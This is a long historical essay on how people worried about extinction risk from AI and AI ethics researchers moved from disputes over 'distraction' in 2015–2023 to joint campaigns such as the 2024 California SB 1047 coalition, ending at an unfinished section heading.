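# How people worried about catastrophic AI risk came to see alliances with campaigns on present-day AI harms, 2015–2025

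## Why extinction risk was kept apart from present harms, 2015–2022

The catastrophic-AI-risk community is a loose network of researchers, funders, campaigners and forum writers who mainly worry that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Its members often write of "existential risk" or "x-risk", meaning the chance that AI ends humanity or permanently ruins its future. AI ethics researchers are scholars and advocates who work mainly on present harms, such as biased decisions, deepfakes, job loss and danger to children, and on the power of the companies that cause them. The two groups mostly worked apart between 2015 and 2022, but in 2024 and 2025 some members of the catastrophic-risk community began to campaign alongside people who fight present harms.

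In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2018) called people focused on long-term AI "futurists" and those focused on near-term AI "presentists". Baum, who works at a think tank on global catastrophes, wrote that the division had sharpened in the years just before. Deep learning had started to produce striking results, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) had persuaded some serious people that a machine much cleverer than humans might take over the world. Many of those people held the ethical view that all lives count equally, including future ones, and reasoned that there may be far more future lives than present ones. On that view, an AI catastrophe competes for attention with nuclear war and climate change, and biased software gets little consideration. Baum noted the irony that the same principle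 of equality also motivates opposition to racial bias.

Much of the early money and staff for work on extinction risk came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour. Its members debated strategy in public on two discussion sites, the EA Forum and LessWrong. They were used to ranking problems against one another, and they did the same with AI's problems. The Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, a 2018 interview with Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a practical reason in its introduction. Funding was limited and researchers were few, so someone had to choose what to work on.

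### A funder's arithmetic

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky explained why Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now named Coefficient Giving, would put more senior staff time into AI that year than into any other cause. He judged causes by their importance, by how few others worked on them, and by whether useful work was possible.

His argument starts from "transformative AI", which he defined as AI that causes a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He put the chance of it within 20 years at 10% or more "with moderate robustness", and at 1% or more with high robustness. He then sorted the risks into three groups: misuse of the technology to gain enormous power, a global accident caused by a capable system pursuing a badly specified goal, and other risks, mainly mass job loss and the inequality that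 could follow.

Open Philanthropy was "tentatively less likely" to work on the remaining risks. Karnofsky expected job loss to build up gradually, leaving time to respond. He also thought its potential damage was less extreme and the problem somewhat less neglected, though he said all this could easily change. He did not include algorithmic bias among the risks he sorted, and he thought the systems of 2016 posed few risks and did a good deal of good.

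Suppose a grant could remove the same share of either of two harms, one certain and one that arises only if transformative AI arrives. If the chance of arrival is 10%, the uncertain harm must be more than ten times as large for spending the grant on it to have the higher expected value. If the chance is 1%, it must be more than a hundred times as large. Karnofsky thought the stakes were high enough to more than make up for a probability of only 10%.

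The calculation also needs the chance that arrival leads to catastrophe. Karnofsky gave no figure for this, but his rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely overall. With a purely illustrative figure of one in ten, the chance of disaster within 20 years is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. About 7.4 billion people were alive in 2016, so if the disaster were extinction, the expected loss would be 74 million lives, not counting future generations. A grant that removed one millionth of that risk would save 74 lives in expectation. Whether it would do more good than a grant against present harms depends almost entirely on the "one millionth", which nobody could measure.

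So the ranking depends on more than the famous 10%:

- The funder has to rank by expected value. Someone who believes that the worst-off people alive today have the first claim can accept every number above and still pay for work on bias.
- Useful work has to be possible decades early. Karnofsky called this his biggest reservation, since transformative AI might also be more than 100 years away. Conversations about open technical problems had changed his mind.
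- Other funders have to be leaving the work undone. He thought the case for this fairly strong, with plenty of room for doubt.
- The two harms have to be separate. If mishandling today's systems leaves a society worse placed to handle later ones, money spent on present harms also lowers extinction risk.

The last premise is the weakest, and most of the proposals for cooperation challenged it. Even if all four hold, the argument shows only where the next grant and the next hour of staff time should go, and gives no reason to refuse a joint letter that takes an afternoon. Karnofsky himself saw a chance to help with nearer problems, such as surveillance and automation, as a side benefit, and thought questions about drones and surveillance might be a way into the larger ones.

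Karnofsky's worry about publicity comes closer to a reason for keeping a distance from present-harm campaigns. He believed that attempts to raise the profile of AI risk had already contributed to crude and inaccurate media coverage. He feared that more publicity could bring regulation too early, which would slow useful systems or drive research underground or abroad. It could also turn AI researchers against the whole subject, and he cared about their goodwill. Open Philanthropy had asked for 35 conversations with researchers outside its circle, especially sceptics, and had held 25. Karnofsky did not say so himself, but it follows easily from what he wrote that someone with these fears would be unlikely to seek out a mass movement that wanted AI regulated soon, whatever its reasons.

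### The charge of distraction

Much of the pressure to keep the subjects apart came from people who saw extinction risk as less pressing. In 2016 Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, wrote in the *New York Times* that hand-wringing over superintelligence was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". She meant discrimination by systems already used to sort people, including software whose racial bias led to harsher prison sentences for African-Americans. Baum treated her op-ed as representative. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars, and at a series of White House events in 2016 many speakers urged people to focus on short-term concerns over long-term ones.

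Krakovna (2018), in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, reported often hearing that long-term safety was a distraction from a "real" problem such as algorithmic bias, unemployment or data privacy. She asked what the two efforts were supposedly competing for, starting with media attention. This was the right question, because the claim requires that attention to one subject reduce attention to the other. Neither Crawford nor anyone who answered her had offered a measurement of that effect.

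Oren Etzioni, another well-known AI researcher, challenged the fear itself. In September 2016 he published a survey in *MIT Technology Review* under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. The survey's only question was when superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5% of respondents chose "more than 25 years". Etzioni called that "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and inferred that these respondents saw no threat.

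Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that November in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey and was still very worried. Etzioni had not asked whether AI was a threat, but Bostrom had put that question to the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out "on balance bad" or worse. Bostrom's case also didn't depend on such machines arriving soon. Dafoe and Russell wrote that, by Etzioni's logic, people should ignore climate change as well.

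Etzioni's critics had the better of the argument about the survey. In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous colleague who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. But the exchange did not settle the practical disagreement. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, concluded that Etzioni and Bostrom really differed over how important and feasible it was to work on superhuman AI now, and that a picture of two opposed camps had kept them from discussing it.

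People worried about catastrophic risk seem rarely to have told AI ethics researchers to be quiet in return. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) expected to describe a symmetrical quarrel but found that calls for the other side to back off came "overwhelmingly" from AI ethics. He places himself mostly on the safety side, and many of his examples come from after the open letters of 2023, so this is thin evidence for the earlier years. It does fit Karnofsky's post, in which he ranks present harms low but doesn't criticize anyone for working on them.

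### Proposals to cooperate, 2016–2021

From the start, some people wanted the two groups to work together, and several of them worked on extinction risk themselves. Baum (2016) made an early case for this in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the same autumn as Etzioni's survey. He wanted AI researchers to care more about the effects of their work, governments to build up expertise, and engineers to study problems that present and future AI share. His example was avoiding side effects: a military drone that targets terrorists should not kill civilians, and a future superintelligence that trades shares should not attack people.

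In his 2018 paper, Baum went further and proposed a different division, between those who build AI for its intellectual interest and those who build it for the good of society, whether they worry about the near or distant future. He also advised futurists to lead with present harms, because researchers and officials already cared about them. He thought norms of social responsibility might last until the distant problems became near ones, and some of the people drawn in might come to care about future generations. That part of the plan is a recruitment strategy, and presentists could fairly ask what they were being recruited for. Baum's answer was that they would gain too, from having more researchers who cared about the effects of AI.

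In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh argued that people concerned with near-term and long-term AI issues needed each other. Research directions, policies and working relationships formed around current issues could shape what happens much later, so people concerned with the long term had reason to attend to them. Those concerned with privacy or bias could use the other group's forecasting and contingency planning. ÓhÉigeartaigh was then executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so the proposal came partly from inside the catastrophic-risk community. If he and Cave were right, Karnofsky's last premise is at least partly wrong.

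Prunkl and Whittlestone doubted that "near-term" and "long-term" were categories clear enough to bridge. They split the distinction into four scales: how advanced the AI is, and how distant, certain and extreme its effects are. Research can therefore fall outside both camps. For example, biased algorithms already in use might entrench inequality for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed their own research roughly in this middle area and thought the division into two camps had led others to neglect it. They asked colleagues to state their assumptions and hoped that collaboration would follow.

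In 2021, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed that the two groups cooperate despite their disagreement. They borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which parties settle on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. This suits cases where the dispute looks intractable and the practical problem is urgent. One person might support limits on publishing dangerous research because criminals could exploit it, and another because of what far more capable systems might do later. Activists, lawyers and institutions from both groups, including the Future of Life Institute, had already worked together for years on military uses of AI.

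Stix and Maas assumed that a community has more influence on policy when it presents a united front. They acknowledged that the kind of agreement they proposed could break down without warning when a new question exposed the underlying difference. It could also settle on something as vague as "responsible AI", which would end the argument without changing any policy. Their remedy was to tie each agreement to a concrete measure. Their proposal is the closest of the early ones to a broad coalition, in which groups with different reasons for concern about AI back the same bill, letter or protest. But like the others who made early proposals, they wrote for scholars, engineers and policy specialists, and imagined other experts as partners.

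### What the forums discussed in 2022

By 2022 the community was arguing openly about whether to slow AI down, and possible allies came up only as a side issue. In *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, an August post on his widely read blog, Scott Alexander (2022) addressed a question his readers kept asking, which was why people who feared AI did not treat AI companies as environmentalists treat oil companies. He briefly suggested a coalition of algorithmic-fairness advocates, organised labour, anti-surveillance civil libertarians and conservatives hostile to technology. But he thought the case for turning on the companies was "pretty slim". He wanted to keep the existing alliance with them, because they paid for safety teams and gave those teams access to the latest models. He also argued that a shaming campaign would most hurt DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, because they were the ones that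 could be shamed, and would give the lead to firms that cared less, or to China.

Anyone who depends on the goodwill of AI companies harms their own position by campaigning with the companies' opponents. This is a stronger reason for separation than anything in Karnofsky's arithmetic.

Others doubted that the public mattered much. In *Reform AI Alignment*, a November 2022 post written during a year at OpenAI, Scott Aaronson described an "Orthodox" camp around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who he said saw limited value in public outreach and had little interest in safety research on existing systems. Aaronson counted himself in a "Reform" camp that felt almost a duty to win the public over. Daniel Kokotajlo, answering for the Orthodox in the comments, called this part of the description lopsided but basically right. He wrote that the thing to do was convince the experts, and the public would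 follow. He thought people would be furious if they understood what the industry was doing, but that they would realise it too late.

Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), also feared that companies would use alignment methods to make products extremely cautious and inoffensive, and that people annoyed by them might turn against alignment itself. Stephen Casper accepted this concern on the EA Forum, but rejected the general idea that work on existential safety is separate from work on nearer problems.

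These writers kept the two issues apart mostly because of their priorities, which could change with circumstances. Ties to the companies and doubts about publicity reinforced the separation, but none of the writers made a rule against working with present-harm campaigners.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, addressed several of those doubts that December. In her experience, the AI safety community had dismissed actively slowing AI almost without discussion, and she agreed with another writer that there had been something like a taboo. She thought it odd to call a push for caution a betrayal of friends in the industry. She also asked who "we" meant, since many people outside the community had a stake and could act without damaging its friendships.

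Grace did not propose an alliance with artists or fairness campaigners. When she talked about AI with strangers, their fears sounded to her more like fears of killer machines than of biased algorithms, which gives little reason to think the public needs to hear about present harms first. But she did answer the objection that a badly informed public would demand the wrong measures. She argued that ignorant regulation slows things down every day, usually by accident, and that people who dislike genetic engineering have held it back without knowing how it works. Anyone who accepts that argument and mainly wants AI to go slower can use allies who have never thought about extinction.

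## The 2023 quarrel over whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Three months after Grace's post, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, made slowing AI down a public demand. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the labs would not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The institute eventually counted 31,810 signatures.

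The letter also covered present harms. The signatories asked whether to let machines flood information channels with propaganda, and whether to automate away all the jobs, before asking about nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". They wanted watermarks on synthetic media, outside audits, and liability for harm caused by AI. To support their claim that AI poses profound risks, they cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 critique of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Gebru and Mitchell had lost their jobs at Google in the dispute over that paper.

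The four answered within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by the DAIR Institute, which Gebru founded. They blamed the harms of AI on the people and corporations that deploy it. Coldewey (2023), in *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter*, quoted their list of harms, including exploited workers, data theft and the concentration of power in fewer hands. The four agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking. They objected to the phrase "powerful digital minds", which they thought exaggerated what the systems could do and shifted responsibility from the builders to the machine. They wanted rules that would force companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products produce.

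Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said in the institute's *Elon Musk and Several Other Technologists Call for a Pause* that the focus on hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need".

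Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement with no list of demands. It declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority alongside" other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers explained in a preamble that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisers called it crucial to address harms that people were already feeling, but the sentence itself did not mention those harms.

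Critics reacted more sharply in June than they had to the pause letter. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and a former Google researcher, said that "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" was being used to hijack attention from the problem regulation needed to solve. Meyer heard her argue this at greater length in Berlin on 5 June, and reported it in *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized—it's worse than that* (2023). She described the AI boom as a continuation of the technology industry's assault on privacy and other rights, and said she saw no evidence that malevolent superintelligence was close or would ever come. The same month, the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Crawford had already argued in 2016 that such warnings were a distraction, but in 2023 the chief executives of the leading labs had signed the warning,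 and critics now added an accusation about their motives.

### What each side held against the other

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) listed the grievances in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, first posted in December 2023. They warned that they were describing two stereotypes and that many people fit neither.

AI ethics researchers, on this account, think that people who attach probabilities to extinction have no evidence for the numbers. They see a small, well-off and mostly male group that mistakes its own fears for everyone's and whose members are rarely hurt by biased systems. Many of the researchers had worked for years with little funding or attention, and some had lost their jobs over it, before they watched governments listen to newcomers. They also point out that extinction warnings help AI companies by making their products sound powerful and by letting executives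 ask for rules on future systems while avoiding questions about copyright and surveillance. Even true warnings could help companies in this way, and some of the critics mainly wanted the other side to admit it.

People worried about catastrophic risk complain that their critics dismiss the danger of uncontrollable AI with words like "fetish" and "religion" instead of arguments. They say that capabilities are growing unpredictably and that nobody knows how to ensure a very capable system's goals are compatible with human ones, so they think working only on today's algorithms neglects the larger danger. They also resent the accusation that their concern descends from eugenics, and argue that where an idea came from has no bearing on whether anyone can control AI.

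Bristow and colleagues traced much of the quarrel to one factual disagreement over how likely AI is to escape human control. Values also played a part, since one group tends to consider the greatest number of people, including future ones, while the other gives priority to those who are worst off now.

### What the distraction claim needs

Talk of extinction can distract from present AI harms only if two conditions hold. Both causes must need something in roughly fixed supply, such as front pages, grants or legislative time, and the extra share for extinction must come out of the share for present AI harms. It could just as well come from other topics, such as cryptocurrency or house prices. In 2023 hardly anyone who called extinction warnings a distraction argued for either condition. Blake Richards and three colleagues were an exception. They sketched a mechanism in an essay in the magazine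 *Noema*, but they worried that AI extinction would crowd out climate change, pandemics and nuclear war.

In September 2023, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, responded on the EA Forum to the claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms. He wrote that nobody says complaints about police incompetence distract from police corruption, and that headlines about one would probably lead to more about the other. The literal claim made little sense to him, so he suggested that people were really fighting over the standing of two groups. If governments act on extinction risk, people like Eliezer Yudkowsky seem to have been right all along and people like Gebru seem wrong, and their other beliefs gain or lose credibility accordingly. The police comparison doesn't apply here, because mostly the same people complain about incompetence and corruption. Byrnes advised his own side to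 argue for work on extinction risk, but never for doing it instead of work on present harms.

One commenter thought Byrnes had not understood the sceptic's point of view. The commenter compared someone who finds extinction risk absurd to a police reformer who discovers a mass movement worried that officers are possessed by demons. If an interviewer asked about demons, the reformer would reasonably call them a distraction from corruption. Byrnes replied that even this reformer could welcome the public's anger and redirect it. The commenter liked the reply but wanted the reformer to say clearly that demons don't exist, and added that Gebru's hostility makes sense if she believes the other group does more harm than good, for instance by helping to start OpenAI.

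Bristow and colleagues cite Byrnes's post as an example of how people dismiss ethics researchers' concerns as mere arguments about status. I think his explanation supports those concerns more than he intended, because status is one of the things that really can be scarce. A committee that hears six witnesses has only six places to give, and a minister with one adviser's post to fill can't give it to both groups.

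### The evidence

Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and places himself nearer the extinction-risk camp, complained late in 2023 that people on both sides asserted their view without checking. He checked five kinds of evidence, and thought each of them weak taken alone:

- President Biden's executive order on AI, announced at the end of October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive". The British AI Safety Summit in November is evidence the other way, since three of its four roundtables on risk were about subjects related to extinction. Grunewald gave this less weight because an international summit has reason to choose global risks.
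- Google searches for AI ethics advocates and organisations mostly held steady or rose after the spring of 2023. In a simple causal model of searches since January 2022, a rise of one standard deviation in interest in extinction risk went with a fall of 0.3 in interest in copyright (95% interval 0.1 to 0.4) and a rise of 0.3 in interest in the Algorithmic Justice League (0.1 to 0.5). He could not tell most of the other effects from zero.
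- AI ethics advocates gained followers on Twitter faster during and after the wave of extinction coverage. Whittaker, Bender and Arvind Narayanan, a critic of AI hype, had sudden jumps.
- The Ford and MacArthur foundations made major grants to AI ethics groups in 2023, though he couldn't be sure that the MacArthur grants came after the spring. On 1 November ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, with no timeline.
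- People often say that nobody accuses climate campaigners of distracting from lost habitats or dirty air. Grunewald was unsure about this one. He suspected that the complaint is rare because few environmentalists care only about immediate harms, and thought there perhaps ought to be more of it, given that air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide.

Most of this evidence doesn't show how AI ethics would have fared without the extinction warnings. ChatGPT had raised interest in all AI topics, so AI ethics could have gained followers and money in 2023 and still ended up with less than it would have had otherwise. Grunewald tried to correct for general interest in AI in his search model, but he conceded that it probably leaves out other shared causes. He can only rule out an obvious collapse in attention to AI ethics.

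He ended up doubting that the question mattered. He argued that the dispute over distraction would end if people agreed on how large the risks are, and might never end otherwise. He seems right about the intellectual disagreement, but his argument is less helpful to a campaigner who has to decide this month whether sharing a platform will hurt her own cause.

Experiments supply the missing comparison. Another EA Forum writer, doing a project for an introductory course on AI safety, surveyed 82 people and varied whether questions about AI safety or AI bias came first. People more concerned about one tended to be more concerned about the other (r = .28). Those asked about safety first gave more support to policy against AI bias (β = .23), and asking about either subject first did not reduce concern about the other. The sample was very small, and the writer tested three outcomes in two directions.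 Six independent tests would have about a one in four chance of producing at least one "significant" result by luck.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction claim rigorously in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 people online for three preregistered experiments between February and June 2024: 3,000 Americans, then 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, then 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

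The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effect on ratings of *immediate* harms is the test of distraction:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability (1–5) | First | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability (1–5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
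| Capability (1–10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1–10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The adjusted P is the probability of an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. Six of the seven effects point towards more concern about present harms, though only the first meets that threshold. The exception, a drop of 0.42 in perceived impact, narrowly missed it. That drop did not reappear in the larger third experiment, so Hoes and Gilardi could fairly say that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. Participants in every group also thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

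*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, took the result as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The data don't support so broad a conclusion. Participants rated each risk separately, so a high rating for extinction did not require a lower one for bias. They also read only a few headlines, once, so the experiments did not test the effect of months of news coverage. And the critics of 2023 were mostly concerned with policy and resources rather than individual opinions. Myers West meant enforcement, Whittaker meant regulation, and Buolamwini said that October that the emphasis on hypothetical harms shifted resources and "legislative attention". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, concluding that the experiments count against distraction in individual minds but leave open what happens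 to funding, expertise and regulators' agendas.

Nobody has measured how legislators divide their time between extinction risk and present harms. A researcher could count hearings, witnesses and staff hours on each subject before and after May 2023, and compare countries where extinction risk did and did not reach the government. Until someone does, the summit's roundtables are about the best evidence for the critics' view, and the executive order is about the best evidence against it. I suspect that extinction warnings crowd out present harms at particular events with short agendas, but mostly not in public opinion.

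The accusation about motive has persisted after the experiments because they don't address motive. In the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Bender still described AI companies' warnings as a way to say "look over here" while the companies exploit workers and damage the environment.

Extinction warnings may also have influenced the public less than either side assumed. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that people become more concerned when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health, and that campaigns centred on extinction had not produced lasting mobilisation. If they are right, people who fear extinction have a self-interested reason to want present harms in the news.

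### Futerman's case for a coalition

Gideon Futerman had already argued on the EA Forum that the two groups had the same opponent. He described GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023, as brand new and did not mention the pause letter. The letter is dated 22 March, and Stein-Perlman (2023) shared it on the same forum on 29 March in *FLI open letter*. Futerman therefore almost certainly wrote before the quarrel over the letter, when a truce would still have been easy.

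Futerman started from the fact that AI systems have only the capabilities and power that people give them. A few companies, chiefly OpenAI and DeepMind, were making decisions for everyone else with almost no oversight. If their systems are "stochastic parrots", which string words together without understanding, he argued, then the pursuit of superhuman AI is an excuse for present harm, and hype gives the companies more power to cause it. If superintelligence is near, the same pursuit risks apocalypse. In both cases, he concluded, the remedy is to slow or stop the research, reduce the hype and put the companies under public control.

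He knew of the earlier proposals to cooperate but thought most of them were too narrow because they addressed researchers. He wanted a mass political campaign that included newspaper articles, protests, copyright suits, competition law and limits on computing power. He said that in his own field, solar geoengineering, much smaller and poorer coalitions had held the technology back for a decade. He also warned that people who wanted faster AI development would soon attack both groups together. The investor Marc Andreessen did roughly that in a June essay that Meyer describes. Andreessen called the fear of extinction unscientific and dismissed worries about bias and hate speech as "niche morality".

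If present and catastrophic harms share a source, some policies that act on that source can address both. Liability is one, because a company that must pay for damage has a reason to be careful with a hiring tool and with a system that could help someone build a weapon. Mandatory audits and disclosure are others. But much present harm comes from elsewhere. In his article on the "Stochastic Parrots" authors' statement, Coldewey gave the example of Clearview AI. Police had reportedly used its facial recognition against an innocent man, and a pause on models more powerful than GPT-4 would not have helped him. An accountable, democratically supervised lab also might not know how to control a superintelligence, if the technical problem is as hard as many in the catastrophic-risk community believe.

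Some policies that reduce the risk of extinction could worsen present harms, and vice versa. A commenter on the survey of 82 people noted that analysts worried about extinction had often wanted few companies in the race, so that none would cut corners to win, but that concentrated power makes present harms worse. Competition law, which is on Futerman's list, has the same problem because it could break the hold of the largest companies but also lead to more companies racing harder. The survey's author answered that other laws could deal with the concentration and that the disagreement was about facts, not principles. That may be true, but a coalition still has to decide which bills to support.

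The best reply to Futerman's post made a similar point about evaluations, the tests that show what a model can do. The commenter wrote that ARC Evals, a group that tested models for dangerous abilities, and a hypothetical AI ethics counterpart would agree that evaluations matter but disagree seriously about which to run. The commenter also expected coalitions to dilute each group's goals and to make people hold back true but strange-sounding claims for fear of embarrassing their allies.

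Another reader answered that each group could run its own tests, because Futerman was proposing joint political work, not a merger. Futerman wanted as many tests as possible, partly because each one would slow the companies down. He accepted that candour might suffer but thought that allies would also bring knowledge his own side lacked. He added that even if a great deal of coalition-building would be bad, that did not refute his argument, because he was only asking for more than there was. There was very little at the time, but by October the Future of Life Institute had added to it by publishing a joint letter with the youth organisation Encode Justice, which called for three American policies against both current and future harms.

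## How joint campaigns with artists, child-safety groups and populists were built, 2024–2025

The joint letter that the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice published in October 2023 could cover both current and future harms. A bill usually deals with one kind of harm, so the campaigns of the next two years needed people to work for bills that addressed other groups' concerns rather than their own.

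Groups concerned with catastrophic risk and groups concerned with present harms built joint campaigns by backing bills aimed at each other's concerns. If such a campaign wins, one partner gets the law it wanted, while the other gets something less definite, such as a precedent or an ally who may return the favour.

### Actors and parents for SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It required developers to follow a written safety protocol, be able to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack.

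The bill's definition of critical harm does not cover cloned voices, sexual deepfakes or lost jobs, so the people who suffer those harms needed another reason to support it.

In California, outside organisations can sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to write it and lobbying for it. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, lists three sponsors of the vetoed bill. One was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the non-profit behind the 2023 extinction statement. Another was Encode Justice, a youth group that had started out fighting algorithmic bias. The third was Economic Security California Action, a progressive group with a clear interest in CalCompute, a public computing cluster in the bill that would give researchers and start-ups low-cost computing power. CalCompute looks more like a provision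 for a partner with separate aims than anything else in the bill does.

The Legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto it. The bill's coalition then sought supporters more publicly. It asked organisations to sign a letter showing that "a broad range of industries" wanted the bill, and offered influencers talking points or a draft script for short videos. The wording was final by then, so groups that joined in September could put pressure on Newsom but could not negotiate changes to the bill.

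SAG-AFTRA, the union of about 160,000 performers, was the most powerful of the September recruits. The Verge's *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety* (2024) published the union's letter. The union described SB 1047's safeguards against bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure, and then harms its members had already suffered, including pornographic deepfakes and stolen likenesses. It called the bill "a measured first step". SAG-AFTRA was tracking 18 other AI bills that year, mostly about issues like replicas and copyright. According to The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California’s AI safety bill*, the union had never before backed an AI bill that was not directly about its own industry.

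The union had separate bills for its members' immediate problems, and Newsom signed two of them, on digital replicas, in mid-September. SB 1047 could help the union by making the state government more used to regulating AI companies.

The National Organization for Women (NOW), the largest feminist organisation in the United States, reasoned similarly. Its president, Christian Nunes, told The Verge that she saw the bill as part of a broader effort to hold large technology companies accountable. NOW had also supported bans on nonconsensual deepfakes. In her letter, Nunes accepted the experts' warnings of catastrophe and added that the dangers "would disproportionately fall on vulnerable groups, including women". This argument gives people mainly concerned with unequal harm a reason to care about a disaster that would hurt everyone.

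For parents, the link was social media. ParentsTogether Action (2024), which says it represents more than three million families, complained in its letter to Newsom of "always playing catch up" with threats to children. It saw SB 1047 as a rare chance to act first. The letter mentioned no harm that AI was already doing to children.

In Nava Voices' *Governor Newsom Time for AI to progress* (2024), the president of the National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA) and a fellow of the Center for AI and Digital Policy urged Newsom to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013. AB 2013, which Newsom signed, required developers to disclose information about their training data, so it was more useful than SB 1047 to people whose recordings might be in that data.

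On 24 September more than 125 actors, directors, musicians and producers published their own letter to Newsom. The Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI* (2024) reported that they thanked him for the replica bills and described SB 1047 as "about protecting everyone". They also reminded him that they had voted for him. A person in contact with the group, whom The Verge did not name, said one of the signatories had written the letter, so the sponsors probably did not simply script it.

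The comedian Adam Conover was among the performers who backed SB 1047, but he did not share the fears behind it. He said in a video that much of the talk about a robot uprising was "fluff and BS and marketing". He supported the bill because he thought the billionaires who run the industry were causing real risks and doing too little about them. In 2021, Stix and Maas had proposed this kind of agreement, in which people back the same measure for different reasons.

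Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in high-risk settings. He wrote that smaller models might be just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He added that in the previous 30 days he had signed over a dozen bills against "specific, known risks".

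Governor Newsom gave the partners what they wanted on replicas and training data but vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk. Some of the celebrities had expected this. The person in contact with them told The Verge that a few felt Newsom had "played them" by signing the replica bills with such fanfare. Whatever his intention, SAG-AFTRA no longer needed his signature on those two bills by the last week of September. It could still embarrass him, but it had lost its best reason to insist that he sign the bills as a package.

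After the veto, Wiener thanked Hollywood, women's groups and youth activists, and said their coalition would "continue to bear fruit". The coalition had made a technical bill famous, but there is little sign that it changed Newsom's mind. He had already sounded inclined to veto the bill at a conference the week before the artists' letter.

### SB 53 and the comparison with social media

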